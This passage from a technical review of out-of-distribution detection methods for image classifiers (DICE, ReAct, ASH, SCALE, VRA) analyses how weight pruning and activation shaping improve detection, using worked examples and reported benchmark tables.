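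Suppose an OOD input has activations (0.2, 1.0, 0.9). Clipping at 1 changes nothing, while DICE lowers the logit of class A from 1.26 to 1.06 and that of class B from 1.33 to 1.00. But unit 3's activation is more than four times its usual level, and DICE keeps all of its 0.9 contribution to class A. DICE can also raise a logit. For an input with activations (1.0, 0, 0), the logit of class B rises from −0.6 to 0 because DICE removes the negative weight.

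### Results on the original tests

Sun and Li compared the plain energy score, ReAct and DICE on the same networks. The CIFAR figures are averages over six OOD sets.

| ID data | Network | FPR95, energy (%) | FPR95, ReAct (%) | FPR95, DICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 26.55 | 26.45 | 20.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 68.45 | 62.27 | 49.72 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 58.41 | 31.43 | 34.75 |

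DICE does much better than clipping on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on average on ImageNet. Clipping is better on the iNaturalist, SUN and Places test sets, but it barely helps on Textures, where DICE reduces FPR95 from 53.72% to 31.72%. The two methods seem to correct partly different errors, and using both gives a lower average FPR95 than either alone.

Even here, removing weights doesn't always help. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, DICE raised FPR95 from 39.40% to 48.59% for the CIFAR-10 network and left it almost unchanged for the CIFAR-100 network.

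### The argument from variance

Sun and Li explain the improvement by variance. Take one class, and treat the contribution of unit i as a random quantity that varies from one OOD input to the next with variance σᵢ². The logit is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. If the contributions are independent, their variances add up, so removing units lowers the variance of the logit by exactly their share:

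Var(f) − Var(f with DICE) = Σ σᵢ², summed over the removed units

Suppose four units have OOD variances of 0.1, 0.1, 2 and 3. The logit has a variance of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 2.28. Keeping only the first two units leaves a variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The OOD logits cluster more tightly, so fewer of them should fall in the ID range.

If the contributions are correlated, each pair also adds twice its covariance to the variance of the logit. Removing a unit can then increase the variance. For example, if the contributions of two units each have variance 1 and their covariance is −1, their sum has variance 0, and removing one unit raises it to 1.

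Sun and Li checked this for the airplane logit, with house numbers as the OOD set, and found that most covariances were close to zero. Small covariances can still add up, because 342 units form 58,311 pairs, and an average covariance of just 0.00001 would add about 1.2 to the variance. Sun and Li also found that the variances of the removed units plus all the covariance terms came to 6.8, while the covariance terms among the kept units came to 2.2, so pruning lowered the variance by 4.6. Covariances do matter, but the argument still holds in this case.

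### What the argument leaves out

Detection depends on the gap between the ID and OOD means relative to the spread, so lower variance alone isn't enough. For example, dividing every logit by ten would cut all the variances by a factor of 100 without improving detection.

Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed, with means 2 apart and an ID variance of 1. If pruning reduces the OOD variance from 5.2 to 0.2, AUROC rises from 79% to 97%. But if pruning also shrinks the gap between the means from 2 to 0.5, AUROC is 68%, lower than before pruning.

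Sun and Li therefore also measured the gap between the average maximum logits of ID and OOD inputs. The table shows the gaps for CIFAR-100 and the error rates they reported for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Fraction removed, p | Mean gap, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 (%) | FPR95, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 26.55 | 58.41 |
| 0.1 | 7.36 | 21.92 | 40.25 |
| 0.3 | 8.04 | 21.75 | 34.70 |
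| 0.5 | 7.99 | 21.76 | 34.58 |
| 0.7 | 7.28 | 21.76 | 34.75 |
| 0.9 | 7.92 | 21.76 | 40.10 |
| 0.99 | not given | 57.57 | 75.79 |

The gap between the means doesn't rise steadily with p, but it is always wider with pruning than without. The variance argument can therefore hold, though it doesn't explain why pruning preserves the gap.

Removing weights may help partly because energy follows the largest logit, which tends to be larger when the logits are noisier. If 1,000 logits are independent and normally distributed around the same mean, the largest is on average 3.24 standard deviations above it. Reducing the standard deviation from 2.28 to 0.45 would lower that maximum by about 5.9. The largest logit of an ID input depends less on noise because the logit of its true class usually stands out anyway. Real logits are correlated, so the actual effect must be smaller, but in the same direction.

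### Which weights do the damage?

Sun and Li compared DICE with other ways of removing 70% of the weights or units on ImageNet:

| What is removed | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Random weights | 76.28 | 76.55 |
| Random units | 83.91 | 64.98 |
| Units with the smallest weight vectors | 90.80 | 49.15 |
| Weights closest to zero (magnitude pruning) | 52.81 | 87.08 |
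| Weights with the lowest average contribution (DICE) | 34.75 | 90.77 |

Removing weights at random also lowers variance, but it makes detection much worse. That is expected, because if contributions are independent, deleting 70% of them at random leaves about 30% of the gap between the means but 55% of the standard deviation, so the gap shrinks by almost half relative to the standard deviation.

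The comparison with magnitude pruning is more informative. Sun and colleagues found that the average activations of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs are roughly equal across units. Vᵢₖ is then nearly proportional to wᵢₖ, so DICE keeps roughly the most positive weights. Magnitude pruning ignores the sign, so it also keeps large negative weights. Those negative weights therefore probably cause most of the 18-point difference in FPR95, and Sun and Li give the same reason. However, Sun and Li chose p = 0.7 for DICE, and magnitude pruning might do better at another setting.

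If the average activations add so little, the training images may be unnecessary. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) selects each class's important features using only the final layer's weights. Combined with a change to the logits, this outperformed LINe, a related method that needs training data to estimate each feature's importance.

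The negative weights probably also explain why so much of the gain comes from removing the first 10% of weights. These weights have the lowest entries in V, which are strongly negative rather than close to zero. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Li found that removing them gave a significant improvement and that removing more changed little. On ImageNet, removing them provides about three quarters of the largest gain in the table. Sun and Li's word "unimportant" better describes the weights in the middle of the ranking, since raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10 changes FPR95 by only 0.01 points.

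The average gap between ID and OOD logits is the gap over the kept weights plus the gap over the removed ones, so pruning widens it only if the removed weights contribute less on average for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Xu and Yang (2024), in *ITP*, argue that DICE meets this condition because it removes the weights whose contributions are lowest on ID data in particular. For example, if the removed weights contribute −1.0 on average for ID inputs and −0.6 for OOD inputs, deleting them raises the average ID logit by 1.0 and the average OOD logit by 0.6, which widens the gap by 0.4.

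Another of Sun and Li's experiments supports this. Here they kept different groups of weights and left out the rest:

| Weights kept | FPR95, CIFAR-10 (%) | FPR95, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest contributions (DICE) | 20.83 | 49.72 |
| Highest and lowest | 24.25 | 59.93 |
| Random | 62.12 | 77.48 |
| Lowest contributions | 91.87 | 99.70 |

A score that ignored the input would accept about 95% of OOD inputs. When the CIFAR-100 detector keeps only the lowest contributions, it accepts 99.70%, which suggests that these weights carry information with the wrong sign, not just noise. The mixed and random figures are identical to those Sun and Li report for magnitude pruning and random weight removal. They are probably the same runs under different names, so they add less evidence than they appear to.

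This fits the Familiarity Hypothesis. If ID inputs activate familiar features more strongly, they also receive larger negative contributions to the scores of the many classes those features count against. Deleting the negative weights would then raise ID scores more than OOD scores. The remaining evidence is mostly positive, and positive evidence explained nearly all the variation in the score in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment. On this account, DICE works at least partly by separating the mean ID and OOD scores, and it also benefits from reducing variance.

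### Important weights cause errors too

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that removing important weights or units can improve detection, so noise from unimportant units isn't the whole problem. They rank weights by sensitivity, which is how much the energy changes when a weight changes slightly, averaged over the training images. For a final-layer weight, this is the probability of the class times the activation of the unit. Unlike a contribution, it doesn't include the weight itself. They remove the least sensitive weights and a small share of the most sensitive ones.

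This gave an average FPR95 of 34.00% on the original ImageNet test, almost the same as DICE despite the different ranking. The comparison slightly favours the newer method, because Chen and colleagues tuned it on real OOD photographs rather than noise. Removing whole units by the same principle did better, at 29.12%, and removing both weights and units reached 25.93%. Removing whole units can therefore work well, despite the 90.80% in Sun and Li's comparison, but the result depends on which units are removed.

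Removing the most sensitive units produced most of the improvement in out-of-distribution detection, while removing the least sensitive helped only marginally. Removing just the most sensitive 0.5% of weights also clearly improved detection. But removing the top 1% lowered classification accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%, whereas removing the bottom 40% lowered it by only about one point. So some of the weights that are most useful for classifying in-distribution inputs also make out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect.

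Chen and colleagues argue that pruning insensitive weights helps because it lowers OOD logits more than ID logits. However, their formula for the reduction uses the absolute value of each weight, so it can't represent the removal of a negative contribution. Pruning does separate ID and OOD scores better, but their plots show that both rise, contrary to their explanation.

Xu and Yang separate the two sources of error more directly. Their method, ITP, starts with a fixed mask like DICE's. For each input, it then deletes any remaining contribution that is unusually large compared with the same weight's contributions on training images of that class. On ImageNet, the limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In the invented layer above, this step could remove the 0.9 from unit 3 that DICE leaves in.

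| ID data | Neither step, FPR95 (%) | Fixed mask only (%) | Unusually large contributions only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.55 | 21.29 | 19.16 | 16.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.45 | 53.60 | 53.73 | 35.03 |
| ImageNet | 58.41 | 33.96 | 51.38 | 22.51 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gain from using the two steps together is larger than the sum of their separate gains. Xu and Yang suggest that noise from the many weak connections in ResNet-50 hides the unusually large contributions until the fixed mask removes that noise. A large error remains after DICE is applied, and much of it comes from weights that DICE keeps because they are important. This problem resembles the one that clipping addresses, except that Xu and Yang look for it in contributions rather than activations.

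### When the unfamiliar images look familiar

A fixed mask can also discard useful information. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested DICE on a standard benchmark. The benchmark separates near-OOD sets, whose images resemble the training classes or are hard to detect, from easier far-OOD sets. They chose DICE's setting using separate validation images that included real OOD examples.

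| ID data | Near-OOD AUROC, energy (%) | Near-OOD AUROC, DICE (%) | Far-OOD AUROC, energy (%) | Far-OOD AUROC, DICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58 | 78.34 | 91.21 | 84.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.91 | 79.38 | 79.77 | 80.01 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50 | 81.78 | 90.86 | 90.80 |
| ImageNet-1k | 75.89 | 73.07 | 89.47 | 90.95 |

DICE is worse than the plain energy score on near-OOD images in all four cases. One plausible reason is that an object that looks like a known one activates the same important units, so the mask leaves its strongest contributions in place. The removed negative weights might have helped, since they can count features of the new object against the class it resembles. The drop on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain, because it also affects far-OOD images. The network was a ResNet-18 rather than the DenseNet-101 of the original test, and the pruning rule may suit one but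 not the other.

### Changing the contributions during training

*Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts from the premise that trained classifiers rely on a few dominant weights, which an unfamiliar input can trigger by accident. During training, its method, SPCP, replaces each contribution wᵢₖhᵢ with min(wᵢₖhᵢ, λ), where the cap λ follows a high percentile of the contributions as they change. No single weight can then decide the class, so the network has to rely on more of them. DICE, by contrast, makes the sum depend on fewer weights.

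With CIFAR-10, SPCP reduced near-OOD FPR95 from 61.34% to 31.67% and far-OOD FPR95 from 41.69% to 20.54%. The improvement was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where Xu and Yang, who also developed SPCP, tested the cap at each stage separately:

| Where the cap applies | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55.62 | 56.59 |
| Only after training | 60.28 | 53.66 |
| Only during training | 55.49 | 51.96 |
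| Both | 55.21 | 50.59 |

Capping contributions only after training helps with far-OOD images but makes near-OOD detection worse, presumably because the network still relies on the large contributions to recognise its own classes. Training with the cap avoids this decline. An ordinary penalty on large weights did less well, with a far-OOD FPR95 of 53.93% at its best setting. This supports the idea that the product of weight and activation matters more than the weight alone. But the cap also changes how the earlier layers learn, so some of the gain may come from better features rather than a more even final sum.

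## Does ASH work because it prunes or because it rescales?

ReAct clips an input's largest activations. ASH, short for "activation shaping", instead keeps the largest activations and sets the rest, which are most of them, to zero. Its best-known version then scales up the activations it keeps. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that ASH separates ID from OOD inputs better than clipping does.

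Every version of ASH first finds the p-th percentile of the input's own penultimate activations and sets everything below it to zero. At p = 90 on ResNet-50, about 205 of the 2,048 units survive. The versions differ in the values they give to the survivors:

- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all one constant, the sum of the original activations divided by the number of survivors. The total therefore stays the same as before pruning.
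- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r). The scaling factor r is the sum of the input's activations before pruning divided by the sum after pruning.
- ASH-RAND gives each one a random value between 0 and 10.

If the activations left after pruning sum to half of the input's total, r is 2 and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(2), or about 7.4. Activations are never negative in these networks, so r can't fall below 1. Unlike ReAct and DICE, ASH needs no statistics from the training data, although someone still has to choose p. On ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues set p to 60 for ASH-P, 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S.

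These are their average FPR95 results with the energy score, on the original ImageNet test and on the six CIFAR test sets that Sun and Li used for DICE:

| ID data | Network | Energy (%) | ASH-P (%) | ASH-B (%) | ASH-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 58.41 | 50.32 | 22.73 | 22.80 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-v2 | 62.39 | 57.15 | 35.66 | 38.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 26.55 | 23.45 | 20.23 | 15.05 |
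| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 68.45 | 64.53 | 48.73 | 41.40 |

Pruning alone gives a small gain in every row, and also changing the values of the remaining activations usually gives a much larger one. On ResNet-50, ASH-B and ASH-S both have a lower (better) average than ReAct's 31.43%, mostly because of Textures, where ASH-S gets 11.93% and ReAct gets 47.30%. ReAct does better than ASH-S on SUN and Places.

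Djurisic and colleagues suggest that large networks produce more features than they need, so removing the redundant ones cleans up the representation. Their accuracy figures support the claim of redundancy. With 90% of the activations removed, ResNet-50 still labels 74.98% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.13% normally. With 99% removed, which leaves about 20 units, it labels 64.98% correctly. But features that are redundant for classification could be just as redundant for detection, so redundancy doesn't explain why removing them improves detection. Djurisic and colleagues ended the paper with a public call for explanations.

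### The ten-unit example again

In the invented example, every weight is 1, so the logit is the sum of the activations. Keeping only the top two units of each vector gives these logits:

| Rule | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| ASH-P | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| ASH-B | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Survivors multiplied by r | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| ASH-S, survivors multiplied by exp(r) | 38.8 | 16.6 |

Pruning alone puts the two inputs in the wrong order, because the OOD input has most of its activation in two units and the ID input doesn't. For the same reason, r is larger for the ID input (6.5 / 2.3 = 2.83) than for the OOD input (6.0 / 5.0 = 1.2). Multiplying by exp(r), which is 16.9 for the ID input and 3.3 for the OOD input, restores the correct order with a wider margin than before pruning. Multiplying by r would only restore the original sums.

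If real networks behaved like this, ASH-B and linear scaling would not help, since neither changes an input's total activation. But ASH-B is one of the two best versions of ASH on ImageNet, and linear scaling also works, with an average FPR95 of 36.72% at p = 90, compared with 58.41% for plain energy. So the example must leave out something important, most likely the weights.

Both rules move activation from an input's weak units to its strong ones. That changes a logit only if the strong and weak units have different weights. Suppose an ID image has a total activation of 6. Its strong units hold 3, with an average weight of 0.5 for the top class, and its weak units hold the other 3, with an average weight of 0. The logit is 1.5, and moving all the activation to the strong units raises it to 3.0. Suppose an OOD image has the same total, but its strong units hold 4 at an average weight of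 0.3 and its weak units hold 2 at 0.1. Its logit rises only from 1.4 to 1.8. The gap between the two logits grows from 0.1 to 1.2, although neither image's total activation has changed.

This seems reasonable for a trained network, because training matches a class's weights to the units that its images activate strongly. A strange image may activate 200 units just as strongly, but those units are less likely to all favour the same class.

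### Which units fire, and how strongly?

At p = 90, every version of ASH keeps the same 205 or so units of a given image. Djurisic and colleagues report four ways of filling in their values on ResNet-50:

| Values given to the survivors | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Random, between 0 and 10 (ASH-RAND) | 59.35 |
| Original values times r | 36.72 |
| One constant that preserves the sum (ASH-B) | 27.58 |
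| Original values times exp(r) (ASH-S) | 22.80 |

ASH-B and linear scaling keep the same units and the same total activation, and differ only in how they divide that total among the units. ASH-B divides it equally and does nine points better. So differences in activation among the kept units worsen detection when they feed directly into the weighted sum. Making the values equal also lowers any spike to the average of the kept units, much as clipping would.

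ASH-RAND also discards the strengths and the original total, leaving only the information about which units were strongest. It does best at p = 65, where it keeps about 717 units and reaches 45.37%. That is 13 points better than plain energy, which uses the exact value of every activation. Knowing which units were strongest is therefore enough to beat the standard score, as one would expect if detection depends mostly on which familiar features are present.

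At p = 90, however, ASH-RAND is slightly worse than plain energy on FPR95, though still better on AUROC. Random values average out less when fewer units remain, so this result probably understates how useful the choice of units is for detection. ASH-B avoids this noise but keeps each input's total activation, which may itself help. Setting the remaining units to the same constant for every input would separate the effect of the choice of units from that of the total.

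How strongly the units fire still matters, since ASH-S has the lowest error rate in the table. But much of ASH-S's advantage comes from the exponential, which combines the strengths into a single number for the whole input.

### A threshold for each input

ReAct has one ceiling for all inputs, whereas ASH computes a new threshold for each one. Djurisic and colleagues also tried ASH with a global threshold, taken from the activations of the whole training set. For ASH-S at p = 90, this raised FPR95 from 22.80% to 54.74%, and no global threshold they tried got below 44.24%. The best result for ASH-B was 22.39% with a threshold for each input and 41.64% with a global one. ASH-B at p = 99 is the only case where the global threshold did better at the same percentile (41.70% against 45.43%), although they conclude that the local threshold is always better.

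The large difference may come from how r is defined. With a local threshold, doubling all of an input's activations doubles both sums and leaves r unchanged, so r depends only on how the activation is distributed. With a fixed threshold, r also depends on the overall level. For example, a fixed threshold of 1.05 keeps the top two units of the invented ID vector, and r is 2.83. Lowering every activation by 5% drops the second unit below the threshold, and r rises to 5.4. A uniformly weak input, which should look unfamiliar, can therefore get a very large multiplier.

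### Scaling without pruning

In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded that the scaling helps and the pruning hurts, so they dropped the pruning. Their method, SCALE, computes r as ASH-S does but multiplies all the activations by exp(r), including the small ones. In the general formula given at the start, g leaves the activations unchanged, every entry of M is 1, and the multiplier r(x) is exp(r).

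The invented ID input now scores 16.9 × 6.5 ≈ 110, and the invented OOD input scores 3.3 × 6.0 ≈ 20. The ID score is 5.5 times the OOD score, compared with 2.3 times under ASH-S.

The gain on real data is smaller but fairly consistent. Xu and colleagues used the same networks and test sets as Djurisic and colleagues:

| Test | FPR95, ASH-S (%) | FPR95, SCALE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, iNaturalist | 11.49 | 9.50 |
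| ImageNet, SUN | 27.98 | 23.27 |
| ImageNet, Places | 39.78 | 34.51 |
| ImageNet, Textures | 11.93 | 12.93 |
| ImageNet, average | 22.80 | 20.05 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 15.05 | 12.57 |
| CIFAR-100, average | 41.40 | 38.99 |

AUROC on the CIFAR tests rises by 0.66 and 0.72 points. Xu and colleagues write that SCALE beats ASH-S on every OOD set, but it is a point worse on Textures. Other methods have since outperformed SCALE. For example, *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines activation shaping with a distance-based score and reports an average FPR95 4.91 points lower than SCALE's.

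The multiplier is large enough to change the nature of the energy score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures how much of the score comes from the top logit alone. On ResNet-50, scaling raises this share from 97.6% to 100.0% for ImageNet photographs and from 92.3% to 99.9% for OOD images. If the biases are small, the score is therefore close to exp(r) · L, where L is the original top logit. When L is positive, ranking inputs by this product is the same as ranking them by

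r + log L

SCALE thus takes an ordinary maximum-logit score and adds a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. If the multiplier were r instead of e^r, the first term would be log r, and near r = 3 a small change in r would count only a third as much. The same two terms appear in ASH-S, with the pruned logit in place of L, so this may be why the exponential works better there than linear scaling.

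Xu and colleagues also say that SCALE is guaranteed not to change classification accuracy, because multiplying all the activations by one number keeps the logits in the same order. That is true if the biases are zero, but the multiplier doesn't scale the biases, so nonzero ones can change the order. Suppose the weighted sums for classes A and B are 1.0 and 0.9, and the biases are 0 and 0.2. The logits are 1.0 and 1.1, so the network picks B. If exp(r) is 10, the logits become 10 and 9.2, and the network picks A. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes the same claim but explicitly assumes zero bias.

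In practice the difference seems tiny. Xu and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 76.12% both with and without SCALE, although they may have inferred the figure rather than measured it. Taking the label from the original logits avoids the issue. So does LTS, a variant that *AdaSCALE* (2025) describes as applying the factor to the logits instead of the activations. This scales the biases too, so the order of the logits can't change.

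Xu and colleagues also used r in training, in a method they call ISH ("intermediate tensor shaping"). They train an already trained network for ten more passes through the data. Each time they update the final layer's weights, they multiply every image's activations by exp(r), so that images with a high r have more influence on the update. They leave the forward computation unchanged. With SCALE as the detector, ISH gave an average FPR95 of 55.73% on ImageNet's near-OOD sets, compared with 59.25% after ten ordinary extra passes. They also found that detection improved with weaker weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, so the reweighting may not account for all of the improvement.

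### Why should r be higher for ID inputs?

Xu and colleagues prove that r should be higher for ID inputs under two assumptions. The first is that an input's activations are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero. Sun and colleagues used the same model for ID inputs, but Xu and colleagues also apply it to OOD inputs, with a different μ and σ. The second assumption is that μ/σ is higher for ID inputs.

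The proposition is that, for some range of percentiles, the largest activations then hold a smaller share of the total for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Since r is one divided by that share, r is higher for ID inputs. Writing γ for μ/σ and p as a fraction, the expected share is approximately

1/r = (1 − p)(γ + C(p)) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ))

φ and Φ are as before, and C(p) is the mean of the top 1 − p fraction of the standard normal distribution, so C(0.9) is 1.75.

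The published proof drops one term and approximates another, but neither step is necessary. The right-hand side falls as γ rises whenever C(p) > φ(γ)/Φ(γ), which holds for every p whose threshold is above zero.

With the values from the earlier model of clipping, γ is 1 for the ID-like activations and 0.5 for the wide, symmetric ones:

| Activations | Mean before scaling | r at p = 0.9 | exp(r) | Mean after scaling |
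|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (ID-like) | 0.54 | 3.93 | 51 | 27.6 |
| Wide (OOD-like) | 0.70 | 3.09 | 22 | 15.4 |

In this model, scaling moves the ID-like mean from below the OOD-like mean to well above it, which clipping could not do. The argument for scaling therefore doesn't depend on ID inputs already scoring higher.

The assumptions are harder to defend. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption of a normal distribution with chi-square tests, which measure how far data depart from an expected shape. They count the results as support because the average p-values, which range from 0.083 to 0.296, are all above the usual cutoff of 0.05. But p-values would average about 0.5 if the assumption were correct, so the tests are evidence against it. The averages are lowest for iNaturalist and Textures, two of the datasets on which SCALE does best.

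SCALE's AUROC on ImageNet rises until p = 0.85 and then falls. The SCALE paper attributes the fall partly to C(p) declining at high percentiles, but by the paper's own formula C(p) never declines. It is 1.55 at p = 0.85, 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99. The paper also suggests a simpler reason, which seems more likely: r becomes unreliable when it depends on very few units.

The proposition establishes only whether ID or OOD inputs have the larger r, so it gives no reason to prefer exp(r) to any other multiplier that increases with r.

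### Clipping and scaling penalise the same pattern

ReAct lowers the largest activations, and ASH-S and SCALE raise them, yet all three improve detection on ResNet-50. The behavior of r mostly explains this apparent contradiction. It is low when a few units hold most of an input's activation, which is the pattern that Sun and colleagues found in OOD images. ReAct clips those few units, so the input loses much of its score. SCALE doesn't clip them, but it multiplies all of the input's activations by a small factor. Raising the largest activations does no harm here because the factor shrinks as they make up more of the total.

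This is an inference from the two papers. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues checked whether clipping and scaling penalise the same images. However, *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* interprets r in the same way and links it to the spikes that motivated ReAct.

If the inference is right, both methods should do badly wherever OOD inputs have no spikes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) provides data to test this. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each input's activations from largest to smallest and compared the average profiles of ID and OOD inputs. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the strongest activations were higher for OOD inputs, as the spike account requires. With the ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), the strongest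 activations were on average lower for OOD inputs.

Here are their average FPR95 results for the same four cases, on the OpenOOD test sets:

| ID data | Energy (%) | ReAct (%) | ASH-P (%) | ASH-S (%) | SCALE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.24 | 51.12 | 52.55 | 77.47 | 71.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.26 | 54.93 | 55.77 | 54.29 | 54.60 |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.01 | 42.10 | 43.44 | 38.15 | 38.89 |
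| ImageNet | 50.46 | 42.46 | 46.04 | 35.05 | 34.02 |

Clipping and scaling both help most on ImageNet, where OOD inputs have spikes, and both make detection worse on CIFAR-10, where OOD inputs don't. This is consistent with their effect depending on spikes. But the datasets rank in the same order for ASH-P, which leaves spikes unchanged, so the pattern may reflect something more general about these networks. Scaling also helps noticeably on ImageNet-200, where the average profile gives no reason to expect an improvement.

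### Does pruning hurt?

Xu and colleagues put their conclusion about ASH more strongly in the abstract of the 2024 conference version, writing that the benefits "derive only from scaling, while pruning is detrimental." Their evidence is that SCALE, which is ASH-S without the pruning, usually beats ASH-S, and that when they tested pruning by itself on ImageNet, AUROC fell steadily as p increased.

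Their theory supports the same conclusion. If the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, then removing the rest reduces the total by a larger fraction for ID inputs, as in the invented example.

Yet ASH-P beat plain energy in all four of Djurisic and colleagues' comparisons, including on ResNet-50, where its FPR95 was 50.32% against 58.41%. The choice of test images doesn't explain the conflict. Xu and colleagues ran their main ImageNet experiments on the OpenOOD sets, and Guglielmo and Masana tested ASH-P on those same sets with the same kind of network. ASH-P had a lower FPR95 than plain energy on all five sets, averaging 46.04% against 50.46%.

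The amount of pruning may explain part of it. Djurisic and colleagues used p = 60 for ASH-P, which removes only the weakest activations. Pruning this lightly could raise AUROC above that of plain energy, even if AUROC falls as p rises further.

The theory predicts the effect of pruning poorly. Guglielmo and Masana checked its main condition, that μ/σ is higher for ID inputs, and found that it fails in three of the four cases in the table. Judging by the activation profiles, the exception is ImageNet. The theory therefore predicts that pruning will hurt on ImageNet and help in the other three cases. Instead, pruning helps most on ImageNet and does worse than plain energy only on CIFAR-10, where the result is uncertain because it varied by about nine points between training runs. The theory does better for scaling, which helps on ImageNet and hurts on CIFAR-10, as predicted.

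This difference makes sense once we consider the class weights. SCALE multiplies every unit's contribution by the same number, so ignoring the weights does little harm to an argument about scaling. Pruning removes particular units, so its effect on a logit depends on their weights. Xu and colleagues relate activations to logits using a step from the ReAct paper that treats all units alike, so they assume that pruning an activation lowers the score whatever its weight.

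When ASH prunes the weakest 65% of activations, ResNet-50's accuracy falls only from 76.13% to 76.01%, so those activations hardly affect which class ranks first. Some of them have negative weights for that class, and removing those raises its logit. Much of DICE's improvement came from deleting negative contributions, and light pruning may remove some of the same ones.

Once activations are scaled, it matters much less whether the small ones are pruned. In the OpenOOD table, SCALE and ASH-S are within about a point of each other except on CIFAR-10, where both do far worse than leaving the activations unchanged. ASH-S is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. On ImageNet, SCALE scores 16 points higher than plain energy, and one of those points comes from leaving out the pruning.

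ASH-S may also prune more than it should, because it needs a high p to make r informative, and the same p removes 90% of the units. One could compute r at p = 85 and prune at p = 60, but neither Djurisic and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report that combination.

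## Is there a best way to reshape each activation?

ReAct and ASH began as educated guesses about what to do with unusual activations. Several later papers instead try to derive the best shaping function g from a definition of what it should achieve. They consider only functions that change each activation according to its own value, which excludes ASH and SCALE, where the change also depends on the rest of the vector.

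### The optimum behind VRA

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, start from two aims. (They are a different group from the one behind SCALE.) The average shaped activation should differ as much as possible between ID and OOD inputs, and the ID activations should change as little as possible. Let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be the densities of the activation value z, meaning how often ID and OOD inputs produce it. The aims become one quantity to minimise:

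E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

E_in and E_out are averages over ID and OOD inputs, and λ sets how much change to accept in return for a wider gap. Written as an integral over z, the quantity to be summed at each value is

(g(z) − z)² p_in(z) − 2λg(z)(p_in(z) − p_out(z))

This depends on g only at that one value, so each value has its own small minimisation problem. Setting the derivative with respect to g(z) to zero gives

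g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

If OOD inputs produce a value more often than ID inputs do, the ratio is above 1 and the function lowers that value. It raises other values by at most λ, but has no limit on how far it can lower a value.

Here is an invented case in which activations take only three values:

| Activation z | Share of ID activations | Share of OOD activations | Ratio | g(z), λ = 0.5 | g(z), λ = 1 |
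|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3.0 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.50 |

Before shaping, the average activation is 0.96 for ID inputs and 1.14 for OOD inputs, when the ID average should be the higher one. Shaping with λ = 1 lowers the OOD average to 0.69 and leaves the ID average at 0.96. The ID average is the same for any λ because the ratio p_out/p_in averages exactly 1 over ID inputs, as long as ID inputs can produce every value that OOD inputs do.

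With λ = 1, the activations 1.0 and 3.0 both become 1.5, which looks like clipping. With λ = 2, the 3.0 drops to 0 while the 1.0 rises to 2.0. A strong enough correction therefore maps large activations to lower values than moderate ones. If OOD inputs have a much longer upper tail than ID inputs, the ratio grows without bound as the activation increases, and the reshaped value falls towards minus infinity.

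### Two thresholds and a constant

To see what the function looks like on real data, Xu and colleagues estimated both densities with histograms, using ImageNet photographs and several OOD sets. The optimal function lowered very small and very large activations and raised those in between. VRA (variational rectified activation) approximates this with two thresholds, α and β. It sets activations below α to zero, leaves those in between unchanged, and replaces those above β with β. With α = 0, it is the same as ReAct.

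VRA+ also adds a constant γ to activations between α and β. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, an activation of 0.2 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.4 and 3.0 becomes 1.0. Moderate activations can therefore become larger than activations that were originally very large, as they do in the formula when λ is large.

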